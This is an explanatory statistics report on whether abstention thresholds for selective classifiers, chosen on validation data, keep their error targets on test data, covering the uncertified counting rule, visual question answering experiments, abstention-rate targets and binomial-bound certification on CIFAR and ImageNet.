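# Whether abstention thresholds chosen on validation data keep their error targets on test data

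## How an abstention threshold is chosen and how its error target is checked

A selective classifier is a classifier that can abstain from answering, which usually means passing the case to someone slower and more careful, such as a radiologist or a loan officer. Almost all selective classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer and give the answer only when the score reaches a threshold. Whoever runs the system normally chooses the threshold on a set of labelled examples, the validation set, so that the error rate among the answered examples stays within a target such as 5%. The threshold then stays fixed for new inputs. The error rate among the answered new inputs may still differ from the target, by an amount that depends on how many validation examples there were and how closely the new inputs resemble them.

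### Coverage and selective risk

C. K. Chow derived optimal rules for abstaining in a 1957 paper on character recognition. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), that paper covered two versions of the problem, one with a fixed penalty for each abstention and one with a cap on how often the system may abstain. In the first version, the best system abstains whenever the expected penalty for a mistake on an input exceeds the penalty for abstaining. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

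The costs of errors and abstentions are often hard to state, because outcomes such as a misdiagnosis and an hour of a specialist's time are not measured in the same units. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives this difficulty as the reason for a different formulation, which it traces to Pietraszek in 2005. In this formulation, the user sets the tolerable error rate among answered inputs, and the classifier answers as many inputs as possible within that limit. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010), which adopted the name "selective classification" for the whole field, describes the same goal with the example of a user who wants a classifier that meets an error constraint of 2% while covering as much of the domain as possible.

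Two quantities describe such a system. Write f for the classifier, κ for the confidence score and τ for the threshold, and let X be a random input with correct label Y. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers:

φ(τ) = P( κ(X) ≥ τ )

Selective risk is the error rate among the answered inputs only:

R(τ) = P( f(X) ≠ Y | κ(X) ≥ τ )

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) states the problem as maximising coverage φ while keeping selective risk R at or below a target r. If the system answers nothing, the selective risk is undefined, not zero.

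The usual confidence score is the probability that the classifier gives to its top answer, though some systems train a second model to predict whether the answer is right. Only the order of the scores determines which sets of inputs a threshold can select, so a score can greatly overstate the probability of being right and still work well for abstention. The ideal score would rank inputs by their true probability of error. Franc and colleagues prove that, with such a ranking, the best system for a given target answers every input below a cutoff on that probability, and that the cutoff is at or above the target. The cutoff can exceed the target because the target applies to the average error over all answered inputs. With a target of 5%, the system can answer an input with a 10% chance of error if easier inputs keep the average within the target. Inputs just inside the threshold are therefore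 usually more likely to be wrong than the target rate, and small changes in the threshold affect the error rate more than the average would suggest.

Finding that cutoff exactly requires knowing the distribution that generates the data, which nobody knows. El-Yaniv and Wiener therefore call both coverage and risk "unknown quantities". In practice, people estimate them by counting.

### Choosing the threshold by counting errors

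The simplest method makes no allowance for sampling error, so this report calls it the uncertified rule. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, call it "naive" and describe it as common in practice. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, calls it the "point rule".

1. Run the classifier on the validation examples and record each confidence score and whether the answer was right.
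2. Sort the examples from most to least confident.
3. Go down the list and, at each rank k, divide the number of errors among the first k examples by k.
4. Find the rank furthest down the list at which this running error rate is still within the target, and use the score at that rank as the threshold.

It is enough to try the scores that occur in the validation set, because the measured risk changes only when the threshold crosses one of them. Ten invented examples with a target of 20% show the whole procedure:

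| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Errors so far | Running error rate | Within 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0 | 0% | yes |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 0 | 0% | yes |
| 3 | 0.96 | right | 0 | 0% | yes |
| 4 | 0.93 | wrong | 1 | 25.0% | no |
| 5 | 0.91 | right | 1 | 20.0% | yes |
| 6 | 0.88 | right | 1 | 16.7% | yes |
| 7 | 0.84 | right | 1 | 14.3% | yes |
| 8 | 0.80 | wrong | 2 | 25.0% | no |
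| 9 | 0.71 | right | 2 | 22.2% | no |
| 10 | 0.62 | wrong | 3 | 30.0% | no |

The threshold is 0.84, which gives 70% coverage and a measured risk of 14.3%. The running error rate exceeds the target at rank 4 but meets it again at rank 5. If the search had stopped at the first breach, the model would have answered three inputs instead of seven. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) notes that, in selective classification generally, risk need not rise steadily as the threshold falls.

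No threshold can separate examples with equal scores, so the rule must include all of them or none. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) treats them as one block, which also prevents anyone from breaking the tie by looking at which answers were right. If ranks 7 and 8 had both scored 0.84, the rule would have fallen back to rank 6. The error rate is erratic at the top of the list, because a single example can only give 0% or 100%, so Brom requires at least 20 answered examples before a threshold can qualify. If no threshold qualifies, the system abstains on everything. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on thresholds for image classifiers, reports the error rate in that case as undefined, since a zero would make total abstention look like perfect accuracy.

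In the small table, the measured risk ended well below the target. With hundreds of examples, it ends just below the target, because each added example changes the running error rate only slightly. If no scores are tied and the rule stops before the end of the list, the next example is always an error, because including a correct one would lower the running error rate and raise coverage. A cutoff chosen this way tends to look slightly better on the validation set than it really is, and this bias matters most when the set is small.

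### A worked example

Suppose the validation set has 1,000 examples and the target risk is 5%. The rule finds a threshold at which the system answers 600 of them and gets 30 wrong, a measured risk of exactly 5.0%. This figure is no evidence that the target holds on new data, because the rule selected the threshold to meet the target on these examples. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that when the same data are used to choose and evaluate a threshold, the error counts no longer behave like independent draws under a fixed rule. The check therefore needs fresh labelled data and an unchanged threshold. *LEC* (2025), which presents a method for controlling the error rate of answered inputs, describes choosing the threshold on one dataset and checking it on another as the standard protocol.

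Suppose the test set has another 1,000 examples. With the same threshold, the system answers 610 and gets 37 wrong, so the achieved risk is 37/610, or 6.1%. The transfer gap, meaning achieved risk minus target risk, is about +1.1 percentage points. A positive gap means the system missed its target. Relative to the target, the gap is 21%, which sounds much larger but describes the same roughly seven extra mistakes. Coverage rose from 60% to 61%.

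Is a gap of 1.1 points a sign that something went wrong? An error rate measured on n answered inputs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. The validation and test sets are separate samples, so their variances add. If the true risk is 5% in both, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/600 + 1/610)) ≈ 0.0125

or 1.25 points. (Using the two observed rates instead gives 1.31.) The observed gap is 0.85 standard errors. Two samples with the same true error rate would produce a gap at least this large in the bad direction about one time in five, so this one is well within chance. The calculation treats the threshold as though somebody had fixed it in advance, and the small bias from the search makes a positive gap slightly less surprising still.

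This result does not show that the threshold has transferred. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.5 to +3.6 points, and a true increase of three points would be a serious failure for a system with a 5% target. Brom points out that, in general, an interval containing zero is not evidence that two things are alike. A thousand examples in each set is too few to determine whether the error rates differ by one percentage point. Each set would need roughly 3,200 answered examples for a gap of this size to reach the usual cutoff of 1.96 standard errors.

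### Coverage at a fixed risk

Many papers on selective classification report a number such as "coverage at 1% risk", which usually doesn't test whether a threshold chosen on validation data keeps its error target on test data. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) studied systems that answer questions about images. For each risk level, they computed the largest coverage obtainable on the test set itself. One of their models could answer 6.8% of test questions at 1% risk when the confidence score was the probability of its top answer, and 15.6% when a separately trained network supplied the score.

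That is a fair way to compare two scores, since each gets its best possible threshold. But finding that threshold takes the test labels, so the risk is at most 1% by construction, and would be even if the test set had nothing in common with the data used to build the system. The result therefore doesn't show whether a threshold chosen on other data would meet the 1% target on the test set. Whitehead and colleagues say this clearly, and note that in practice somebody has to choose the threshold beforehand, for example on a validation set.

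The coverage found by searching with the test labels is still useful for comparison. The coverage gap is the coverage actually achieved minus the best coverage available on the test set at the target risk. In the worked example, suppose that a search with the test labels would have stopped at 560 answers (56% coverage) with 28 errors, an error rate of 5.0%. With the validation threshold, the system answered 610 inputs (61%), so the coverage gap is +5 points. A positive gap usually accompanies a missed target, because the system answered inputs on which it should have abstained. A negative gap means that the threshold made the system abstain more than necessary. The coverage gap differs from the one-point rise in coverage between the validation and test sets, which can be computed without test labels and reflects only how many inputs passed the threshold.

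### True risk, measured risk and repeated splits

A fixed threshold's true risk is the error rate it would have on unlimited inputs from a given source. A test set gives a noisy estimate of that rate. If the true risk is exactly 5%, most test sets with 610 answered inputs will show an error rate between 3.3% and 6.7%. Some methods accept a threshold only when an upper confidence bound on its risk is within the target, and their guarantees apply to the true risk. *ShiftGuard* states explicitly that its guarantee does not extend to the particular test sample.

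A single split into validation and test data gives one gap, which depends on how the data happened to be split, so the experiment should be repeated with new splits. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend this for checking conformal prediction, a related family of methods that return sets of possible labels, and the same procedure works for abstention thresholds. All the scores are computed once. Each round then shuffles them, splits them into validation and test parts, chooses the threshold on the first part and measures the risk on the second. They suggest at least 100 rounds, which take little compute because the classifier doesn't have to run again. The violation rate is the share of rounds in which the achieved risk exceeds the target.

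The violation rate and the average gap can lead to quite different judgments of the same rule. Brom gives a heuristic argument for why. The uncertified rule stops about where the measured risk meets the target, so the true risk at the chosen threshold is close to the target, sometimes slightly above it and sometimes slightly below. The target therefore holds on new data with a probability near one half. Across many splits, the average gap may be almost zero even though the system misses its target in about half of them. Someone who will deploy hundreds of systems may care about the average gap, but a hospital that will deploy one probably cares about the violation rate.

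Papers also differ in what they count as a violation. Zhou and Wang count one whenever the measured risk on the test part exceeds the target and the system answered at least one input. Noise in the test set can therefore produce a violation even when the threshold's true risk is within the target. With a 5% target, a threshold whose true risk is 4.5% will show more than 5% in about 28% of test sets with 610 answered inputs, and in about 3% of test sets with ten times as many. Brom avoids this problem by treating a fixed pool of items as the whole population, drawing thousands of validation samples from it, and judging each chosen threshold by its error rate on the full pool. The pool is itself a sample, so Brom resamples it 200 times when comparing rules to allow for this.

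The number of trials also limits how precisely the violation rate can be estimated. If the target fails in half of 50 independent trials, the standard error of the violation rate is 7 percentage points, so Zhou and Wang ask authors to report a confidence interval with it. Repeated splits of one dataset are not fully independent, because they reuse the same examples.

### Chance and different data

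The arithmetic so far assumes that the validation and test examples are of the same kind. The usual formal version of this assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples doesn't change their joint distribution, so only chance decides which of them land in the validation set. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) assumes this stronger condition when it defines coverage and risk, then drops it later because it studies data that shift.

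The assumption holds by construction when one dataset is split at random, but it generally fails when the data are split along a natural boundary. Zhou and Wang give the example of a fault detector whose threshold is chosen on recordings from some types of machine and then used on other types. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a model that predicts disease from MRI scans. Half of its calibration scans are from infants and half from adults, but the patients it will be used on are 5% infants and 95% adults.

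Suppose that in the MRI case the system answers equally often in both groups, and that 2% of its answers are wrong for infants and 8% for adults. Its selective risk is then 5% on the balanced validation set, which is on target, but 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 8% = 7.7% among the real patients. The classifier, the threshold and the error rate within each group are the same in both calculations.

A validation set can thus mislead in two ways: by chance, because it is a finite sample, and by coming from different data. The first error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of validation examples. Adding more examples from the same source does not reduce the second, so a million balanced scans would only give a more precise error rate for balanced data. On a single test set, a gap of 2.7 points might come from either. Zhou and Wang recommend pooling the data, splitting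 them at random many times, and running the same rule on each split to help tell the two apart. If the target holds under random splits but fails when the data are split by machine type or age, the difference between the groups caused the failure.

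## Visual questions from one dataset: gaps of a fraction of a point

In visual question answering, a model answers a written question about a photograph. Researchers measured the transfer gap directly for this task in 2022 and 2023. They took validation and test questions from a single dataset, so little besides chance could move the achieved risk away from the target. Newer models have long overtaken the ones they tested, but for any model, the size of the gap depends mostly on how many questions it answers and how many it gets wrong.

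### Splitting by photograph

Whitehead and colleagues used VQA v2, a dataset of questions about photographs with ten human answers to each question. The answers for its official test set are not public. They therefore trained their models on the official training data and divided the official validation data into three parts:

| Use | Share | Photographs | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a separate confidence model | 40% | 16,202 | 86,138 |
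| Choosing thresholds | 10% | 4,050 | 21,878 |
| Testing | 50% | 20,252 | 106,338 |

No photograph appears in more than one part of the dataset. Each photograph has more than five questions on average, and a blurred or cluttered one probably makes all of its questions harder. If the validation and test sets had shared photographs, the validation set would have resembled the test set more closely than it resembles questions about new photographs, and the gaps might have looked too small.

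Answers in this dataset can earn partial credit. An answer gets full credit if it matches at least four of the ten human answers, and 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3 if it matches three, two or one. Selective risk is the average credit lost over the answered questions, so an answer that matches three human answers counts as a tenth of an error.

### Two confidence scores

The simpler of the two scores is MaxProb, the probability the model gives its top answer. It is the usual choice and needs no extra training. One weakness is that synonyms can lower the score. For example, a model may put nearly all its probability on fine weather but split it between "sunny" and "clear", so neither answer scores high.

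The other score comes from the Selector, a small neural network that Whitehead and colleagues trained on the 86,138 questions set aside for it. They froze the answering model and gave the Selector that model's internal representations of the image, the question, the two combined, and the answer. The Selector learns to predict how much credit the answer will get, including partial credit. With CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of their four models, this Selector allowed 12.9% coverage at 1% risk on the validation questions, compared with 6.5% for one trained only to classify answers as right or wrong.

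The Selector has to be trained on questions that the answering model has not trained on, because a model is right unusually often on its own training data. A Selector trained on those answers could learn to predict that the model is nearly always right.

### The VisualBERT experiment

Whitehead and colleagues tested thresholds on one model, VisualBERT, which gets about 68% credit when it answers every question. For each score and each of four targets, they chose a threshold on the 21,878 validation questions and applied it unchanged to the 106,338 test questions. They then compared its risk and coverage with those of the best threshold on the test set for the same target. The risk at that best threshold is almost exactly the target, so the difference in risk is effectively the transfer gap, and the difference in coverage is the coverage gap.

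Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues produced two sets of figures. They published the first in *Appendix to Reliable Visual Question Answering*, with the 2022 conference paper. They later found that their software had supplied slightly altered human answers, for example by replacing some outside a vocabulary of about 3,000, so they recomputed everything with the original annotations. All gaps below are in percentage points.

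| Target risk | Score | Risk gap, 2022 | Risk gap, corrected | Coverage gap, 2022 | Coverage gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | MaxProb | +0.12 | +0.11 | +0.92 | +0.91 |
| 1% | Selector | +0.14 | +0.22 | +2.00 | +2.79 |
| 5% | MaxProb | −0.14 | −0.20 | −0.55 | −0.68 |
| 5% | Selector | +0.25 | +0.26 | +1.09 | +0.89 |
| 10% | MaxProb | +0.17 | +0.26 | +0.81 | +0.82 |
| 10% | Selector | +0.17 | +0.22 | +0.59 | +0.74 |
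| 20% | MaxProb | −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.34 |
| 20% | Selector | −0.23 | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.36 |

The correction changed each risk gap by at most 0.09 points, and no gap changed sign. In both versions, the system missed its target in five of the eight cases, always by about a quarter of a point or less. Whitehead and colleagues concluded that the thresholds "generalize reasonably well".

That description is fair for targets of 10% or 20%, but at 1% it depends on what the target is for. The Selector's original gap of 0.14 points is small in absolute terms but is a seventh of the target, and the corrected gap of 0.22 is more than a fifth. With the corrected gap, someone who promised at most one error in 100 answers would deliver about one in 82.

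The coverage gaps are larger than the risk gaps, especially for the Selector at 1%. There, the system would have answered 10.67% of the questions with the best test threshold, but it answered 13.46% with the validation threshold, about a quarter more. Multiplying coverage by risk gives the number of errors at each threshold, and the difference is about 61 errors on roughly 3,000 extra questions, an error rate of about 2%. Those questions were nearly as easy as the others it answered, so the system could answer many of them without raising its risk much.

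At a 20% target the same calculation comes out quite differently. The questions between the two thresholds had an error rate of about 57%, so a few hundred of them were enough to move the risk by 0.17 points. In general, if the questions between the two thresholds have error rate m, the target is r and the system answers a share φ at the validation threshold, then

coverage gap ≈ φ × (risk gap) / (m − r)

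When m is close to r, a small error in risk corresponds to a large error in coverage. Errors in either direction can hurt the user. For example, a threshold that is slightly too strict at a 1% target may leave unanswered a large share of the questions that the system could have answered.

### How many errors the threshold rests on

Sampling error alone can explain gaps of this size. At about 13% coverage, the system answers roughly 2,900 of the 21,878 validation questions. If its true risk is 1%, the standard error of the measured risk is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 2,900), or 0.18 points. The test set adds a little more noise, which brings the standard error of the gap to about 0.20 points. The observed gap of +0.22 points is therefore about 1.1 standard errors.

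The table below repeats this for the Selector at all four targets, using the corrected figures. It assumes that each threshold gives about the same coverage on validation and test questions.

| Target risk | Validation questions answered | Errors among them | Standard error of the gap | Observed gap | Standard error as a share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,900 | 29 | 0.20 | +0.22 | 20% |
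| 5% | 7,400 | 370 | 0.28 | +0.26 | 6% |
| 10% | 11,200 | 1,120 | 0.31 | +0.22 | 3% |
| 20% | 17,300 | 3,470 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 2% |

The MaxProb gaps are all within one standard error. Nothing in the eight results calls for an explanation beyond chance.

As the target rises, the standard error grows slightly in absolute terms but falls by a factor of about ten as a share of the target. This is because, for small risks, the relative standard error is close to one divided by the square root of the number of errors. The threshold at 1% is based on about 29 errors among 21,878 labelled questions, which gives a relative standard error of about 19%. A strict target reduces the number of errors because the system answers fewer questions and gets a smaller share of them wrong.

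This also gives a rough idea of how much validation data a strict target needs. To bring the standard error from the validation set down to 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of a 1% target, the system must make about 100 errors on that set, which takes about 10,000 answers. At 13% coverage, that requires about 75,000 labelled questions, more than three times as many as Whitehead and colleagues had. A bigger test set would have helped much less, because the validation set contributes about five sixths of the variance of the gap.

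Risk measured on very few answers has almost no meaning. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting risk estimates from fewer than 50 accepted answers. With 50 answers, one mistake changes the measured risk by two percentage points, and a system with a true risk of 1% has a 60% chance of making no mistakes.

These standard errors are approximate. Partial credit makes them slightly too large, because a score that can fall between 0 and 1 varies less than an all-or-nothing score with the same average. However, some questions share a photograph, which makes the estimates too small, because several questions about one picture provide less information than the same number about different pictures. This second effect is probably small at a 1% target, where the system answers fewer than one question per photograph on average.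 At a 20% target it answers more than four, so the true standard error may be noticeably larger than 0.33.

Errors in the human annotations affect the meaning of the target more than the size of the gap. Whitehead and colleagues hand-checked the answers that received no credit at a strict threshold. For VisualBERT with the Selector, about 15% were arguably acceptable, for instance because the model had answered in the singular and the annotators in the plural. A measured risk of 1% may therefore slightly overstate the real error rate. The overstatement should be about the same in both sets, so subtracting one risk from the other cancels most of it.

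### More models and a second dataset

Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, used the same division of VQA v2 with three models: CLIP-ViL and two sizes of a newer model called OFA. They combined each model with MaxProb or a Selector and varied the training data, which gave 15 systems. For some of these, they trained the Selector in a new way that doesn't require reserving questions for it. They divided the training data into ten parts, trained ten models that each left out one part, and then trained the Selector on each model's answers to the part it had left out.

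*Appendix to Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* reports achieved risks from 0.72% to 1.18% at a 1% target, with an average of 0.99%. CLIP-ViL with a Selector had the lowest risk and answered 13.3% of the test questions, when it could have answered 15.8% within the target. The smaller OFA with MaxProb had the highest risk and answered 5.3%, when it could have answered only 3.5% within the target. Dancette and colleagues also mixed adversarial questions into the test set, and the systems made considerably more errors there at the same thresholds.

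Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, ran a similar check with three other models on VQA v2, again splitting its validation data. They compared four ways of training and running each model and averaged every result over three training runs. They also tested two of the models on NLVR2, a smaller dataset in which the model judges whether a sentence about a pair of images is true. The table shows the range of achieved risks and the number of systems that exceeded the target.

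| Target risk | Dancette and colleagues, VQA v2 | Wieczorek and colleagues, VQA v2 | Wieczorek and colleagues, NLVR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.72–1.18%, 7 of 15 | 0.77–1.23%, 8 of 12 | 0.77–1.17%, 4 of 8 |
| 5% | 4.55–5.23%, 4 of 15 | 5.10–5.30%, 12 of 12 | 4.43–4.93%, 0 of 8 |
| 10% | 9.60–10.35%, 6 of 15 | 10.00–10.43%, 11 of 12 | 9.20–9.87%, 0 of 8 |

The gaps are again a fraction of a point and, as Wieczorek and colleagues note, again largest relative to the target when the target is strict. At a target of 0.5%, one of their systems had an error rate of 0.90% on NLVR2, nearly double the target. They found that results became unstable at targets below about 0.5%, where a few overconfident mistakes can change the result.

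In the middle column, all 12 systems missed the 5% target, but these failures are not independent, because every system used the same validation and test questions. If the test questions happen to be slightly harder than the validation questions, every system will tend to miss in the same direction. On NLVR2, all eight systems had error rates below the 5% target, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency of the uncertified rule to overshoot. Chance differences between the validation and test questions seem the likelier explanation for both results, though two datasets are limited evidence.

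### What one split and one training run leave open

The eight VisualBERT results are even more closely related than those of the 12 systems. They come from one trained model and one split, and for a given score, the questions answered at a 1% target are also among those answered at 5%, 10% and 20%. Five misses out of eight is therefore very weak evidence of how often the rule misses. Estimating a violation rate takes many splits, as in later experiments on machine sounds and fake images. Averaging over training runs, as Wieczorek and colleagues did, reduces the random variation from training but not from the choice of split.

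A single training run also can't show how much the result depends on the model's random starting point. Whitehead and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from an experiment that used a penalty for wrong answers instead of a risk target. A right answer earned its credit, an answer with no credit lost 100 points, and an abstention scored zero. They chose the threshold with the highest total score on the validation questions and applied it to the test set. Over ten random seeds, CLIP-ViL with the Selector had an average risk of 0.60% (standard deviation 0.17 points) and an average coverage of 11.4% (standard deviation 2.1 points).

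When they instead used the test labels to find the best coverage at 1% risk for the same ten models, the standard deviation of coverage was only 0.7 points. The comparison is loose because the two criteria differ, but it suggests that the models were fairly similar in quality and that much of the variation came from choosing a threshold on very few validation errors, about 15 at that coverage and risk. A single run at a strict target could easily have shown a gap half or twice as large as the one in the table.

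### Targets for the abstention rate

Some users care less about the error rate than about how many cases the system passes on, for example because specialists have limited time to handle them. These users can set a target for the abstention rate, which is one minus coverage. To abstain on 30% of inputs, they choose a threshold that 30% of the validation scores fall below. This requires no labels and uses every validation example, including those on which the system abstains.

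The sampling error in the abstention rate is also easier to predict. If the n validation scores are independent draws from one distribution with no ties, and the threshold is the k-th lowest score, the true abstention rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, regardless of the scores' quality. No similar formula exists for selective risk, because it depends on where the errors fall in the ranking.

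With 21,878 validation questions and a coverage target of 13%, the standard error of coverage is about 0.23 points, or less than 2% of the target. For a 1% risk target on the same questions, the standard error is slightly smaller, at 0.18 points, but that is 18% of the target.

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested such targets on language models that solve mathematics problems step by step. In their system, a small network reads the language model's internal state after each token (a word or piece of a word) and estimates the probability that the final answer will be right. The system stops and abstains if the estimate falls below a threshold, so abstention on a problem depends only on the lowest estimate along the way. The threshold for a 30% abstention rate is therefore the value that 30% of these lowest estimates fall below.

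They used two language models and two sets of problems, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and OlympiadBench (competition problems). For each of the four combinations, they trained the small network five times and made 20 random half-and-half splits of the test problems per training run. They set the threshold on one half and measured the abstention rate on the other. The mean absolute difference between achieved and target abstention rates was below 1.2 percentage points for every combination, and the 100 splits behind each result are much stronger evidence about the procedure than a single split.

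Meeting an abstention target does not control the error rate. When Davidov and colleagues had the language model Phi-3 abstain on 90% of problems, 99% of its remaining answers were right on GSM8K but only 64% on OlympiadBench. The abstention rate is easier to monitor after deployment, however, because operators can count abstentions without knowing the right answers. They can see at once if the rate drifts from its target, whereas they need newly labeled data to detect a rise in selective risk.

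## ImageNet and CIFAR: thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

The uncertified rule stops where the measured risk meets the target, so the true risk can easily be just above the target. A certified rule leaves a safety margin whose size depends on the number of validation examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, added such a margin for image classifiers with an algorithm called Selection with Guaranteed Risk. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the same algorithm unchanged to a system that identifies molecules from mass spectra.

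### The exact binomial bound

Suppose somebody fixes a threshold in advance, and the system then answers n validation examples and gets e of them wrong. If the true risk is b, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability b. The upper bound B is the value of b at which e or fewer errors would have probability δ:

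Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) · B^j · (1 − B)^(n − j) = δ

If the true risk were higher than B, the probability of seeing so few errors would be less than δ. The bound therefore falls below the true risk for at most a fraction δ of validation samples. Statisticians call it the Clopper–Pearson bound, after a 1934 paper. Simpler formulas such as Hoeffding's give looser bounds, and the difference matters most on small samples.

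In the earlier worked example, the system answered 600 validation examples and got 30 wrong, a measured risk of 5%. With δ = 10%, the upper bound on the true risk is about 6.3%, so a certified rule would reject that threshold for a 5% target. It would allow at most 22 errors in 600 answers, a measured risk of 3.7%.

If there are no errors, the equation reduces to B = 1 − δ^(1/n), so certifying a target still requires a minimum number of answers. With δ = 10%, certifying a 5% target takes at least 45 answers, and a 1% target takes at least 230.

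### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

The bound holds for one threshold fixed in advance, but the user wants the threshold with the highest coverage. Testing many thresholds gives chance many opportunities to make a bad one look good. Geifman and El-Yaniv limit the number of tests with a binary search over the m validation examples:

1. Sort the examples by confidence and start with the threshold that answers about half of them.
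2. Count the errors among the answered examples and compute the upper bound, using δ/k in place of δ, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
3. If the bound is below the target, move halfway towards answering everything. Otherwise, move halfway towards the strictest threshold that is still possible.
4. Repeat until the search has made k steps, then return the last threshold and its bound.

With 5,000 examples, k is 13. A search that ends at 78.2% coverage first tries 50% and 75%, which pass, then 87.5% and 81%, which fail, and continues in smaller steps. Each of the 13 bounds has a probability of at most δ/13 of being wrong, so by the union bound, which adds these probabilities, the probability that any of them is wrong should be at most δ.

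The algorithm returns the last threshold it tried, even if that one narrowly failed. The guarantee therefore applies to the bound it returns, and the user has to check that this bound is within the target.

If it is, the true selective risk is within the target with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the validation set. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each collected their own validation set from the same source and ran the algorithm with δ = 0.001. On average, at most one of them would get a threshold whose true risk exceeds the target. The guarantee doesn't limit how far that hospital's risk exceeds the target, and the hospital couldn't tell from its validation data that this had happened.

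The guarantee also covers only the average error over all answered inputs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) warn in *Learn then Test* that such guarantees allow all the errors to fall in one class or one group of people.

### The published results

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, and from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They used the probability of the top answer as the confidence score. They split each official validation set at random into two halves, of about 5,000 images each for CIFAR and 25,000 for ImageNet. They chose thresholds on one half, with a tolerance of δ = 0.001, and measured the achieved risk on the other.

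The CIFAR classifiers used VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014. On CIFAR-10, its error rate was about 6.5% when it never abstained.

| Dataset | Target risk | Validation risk | Test risk | Test coverage | Printed upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 78.6 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.49 | 84.7 | 1.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 2.60 | 2.61 | 89.7 | 2.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 3.62 | 3.80 | 93.2 | 3.99 |
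| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 4.54 | 4.86 | 96.0 | 4.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 5.26 | 5.72 | 97.8 | 6.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 1.19 | 1.87 | 21.3 | 1.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 4.25 | 4.13 | 44.5 | 4.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 9.27 | 9.38 | 59.5 | 9.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 | 13.63 | 13.27 | 67.5 | 14.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 18.72 | 18.10 | 77.8 | 19.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25 | 23.80 | 23.95 | 88.3 | 24.99 |

The ImageNet experiments used VGG-16 and a newer network, ResNet-50. In the top-5 task, an answer counts as right if the true class is among the network's five most probable classes. Where the two networks' validation risks differ, the table lists VGG-16's first.

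| Task | Target risk | Validation risk | VGG-16 test risk | VGG-16 coverage | ResNet-50 test risk | ResNet-50 coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 2 | 1.61 | 1.31 | 23.2 | 1.64 | 25.9 |
| Top-1 | 5 | 4.62 | 4.46 | 42.8 | 4.74 | 48.8 |
| Top-1 | 10 | 9.64 / 9.65 | 9.48 | 59.5 | 9.88 | 65.0 |
| Top-1 | 15 | 14.66 | 14.67 | 71.4 | 14.75 | 76.8 |
| Top-1 | 20 | 19.37 | 19.49 | 81.5 | 19.55 | 86.8 |
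| Top-1 | 25 | 24.41 | 24.45 | 91.2 | 24.51 | 96.1 |
| Top-5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 33.4 | 0.85 | 38.1 |
| Top-5 | 2 | 1.81 | 1.79 | 53.5 | 1.89 | 59.4 |
| Top-5 | 3 | 2.81 | 2.90 | 67.4 | 2.73 | 71.0 |
| Top-5 | 4 | 3.81 | 3.79 | 75.9 | 3.58 | 81.6 |
| Top-5 | 5 | 4.81 | 4.96 | 82.6 | 4.64 | 88.5 |
| Top-5 | 6 | 5.63 / 5.81 | 5.77 | 86.7 | 5.52 | 92.3 |
| Top-5 | 7 | 6.63 | 6.94 | 91.1 | 6.29 | 94.8 |

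The achieved risk was within the target in all 38 cases. It was higher than the validation risk in 23 of them, so the margin mattered. On the visual questions, where thresholds had no margin, many of the achieved risks exceeded the target. The 38 cases are far from independent because they come from only three datasets and reuse the same images. They are also far too few to distinguish a 99.9% guarantee from a 95% one.

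### Recomputing the bounds

The printed bounds are too low. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the system answered 78.22% of about 5,000 validation images, or 3,911. It got 31 of those wrong, a risk of 0.79%. With δ = 0.001 divided among 13 steps, the binomial equation gives an upper bound of about 1.48%, while the printed bound is 0.99%.

If the true risk were 0.99%, there would be 31 or fewer errors about 12% of the time. The printed bound therefore holds with about 88% confidence, and only if a single threshold was fixed in advance. Validly certifying a 1% target would have required at most 17 errors among 3,911 answers.

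On the test half, the system answered 3,928 images and got about 36 wrong, an error rate of about 0.9%. That is within the target, but a 95% upper bound from these images alone is about 1.2%, so these results also don't show whether the true error rate meets the target.

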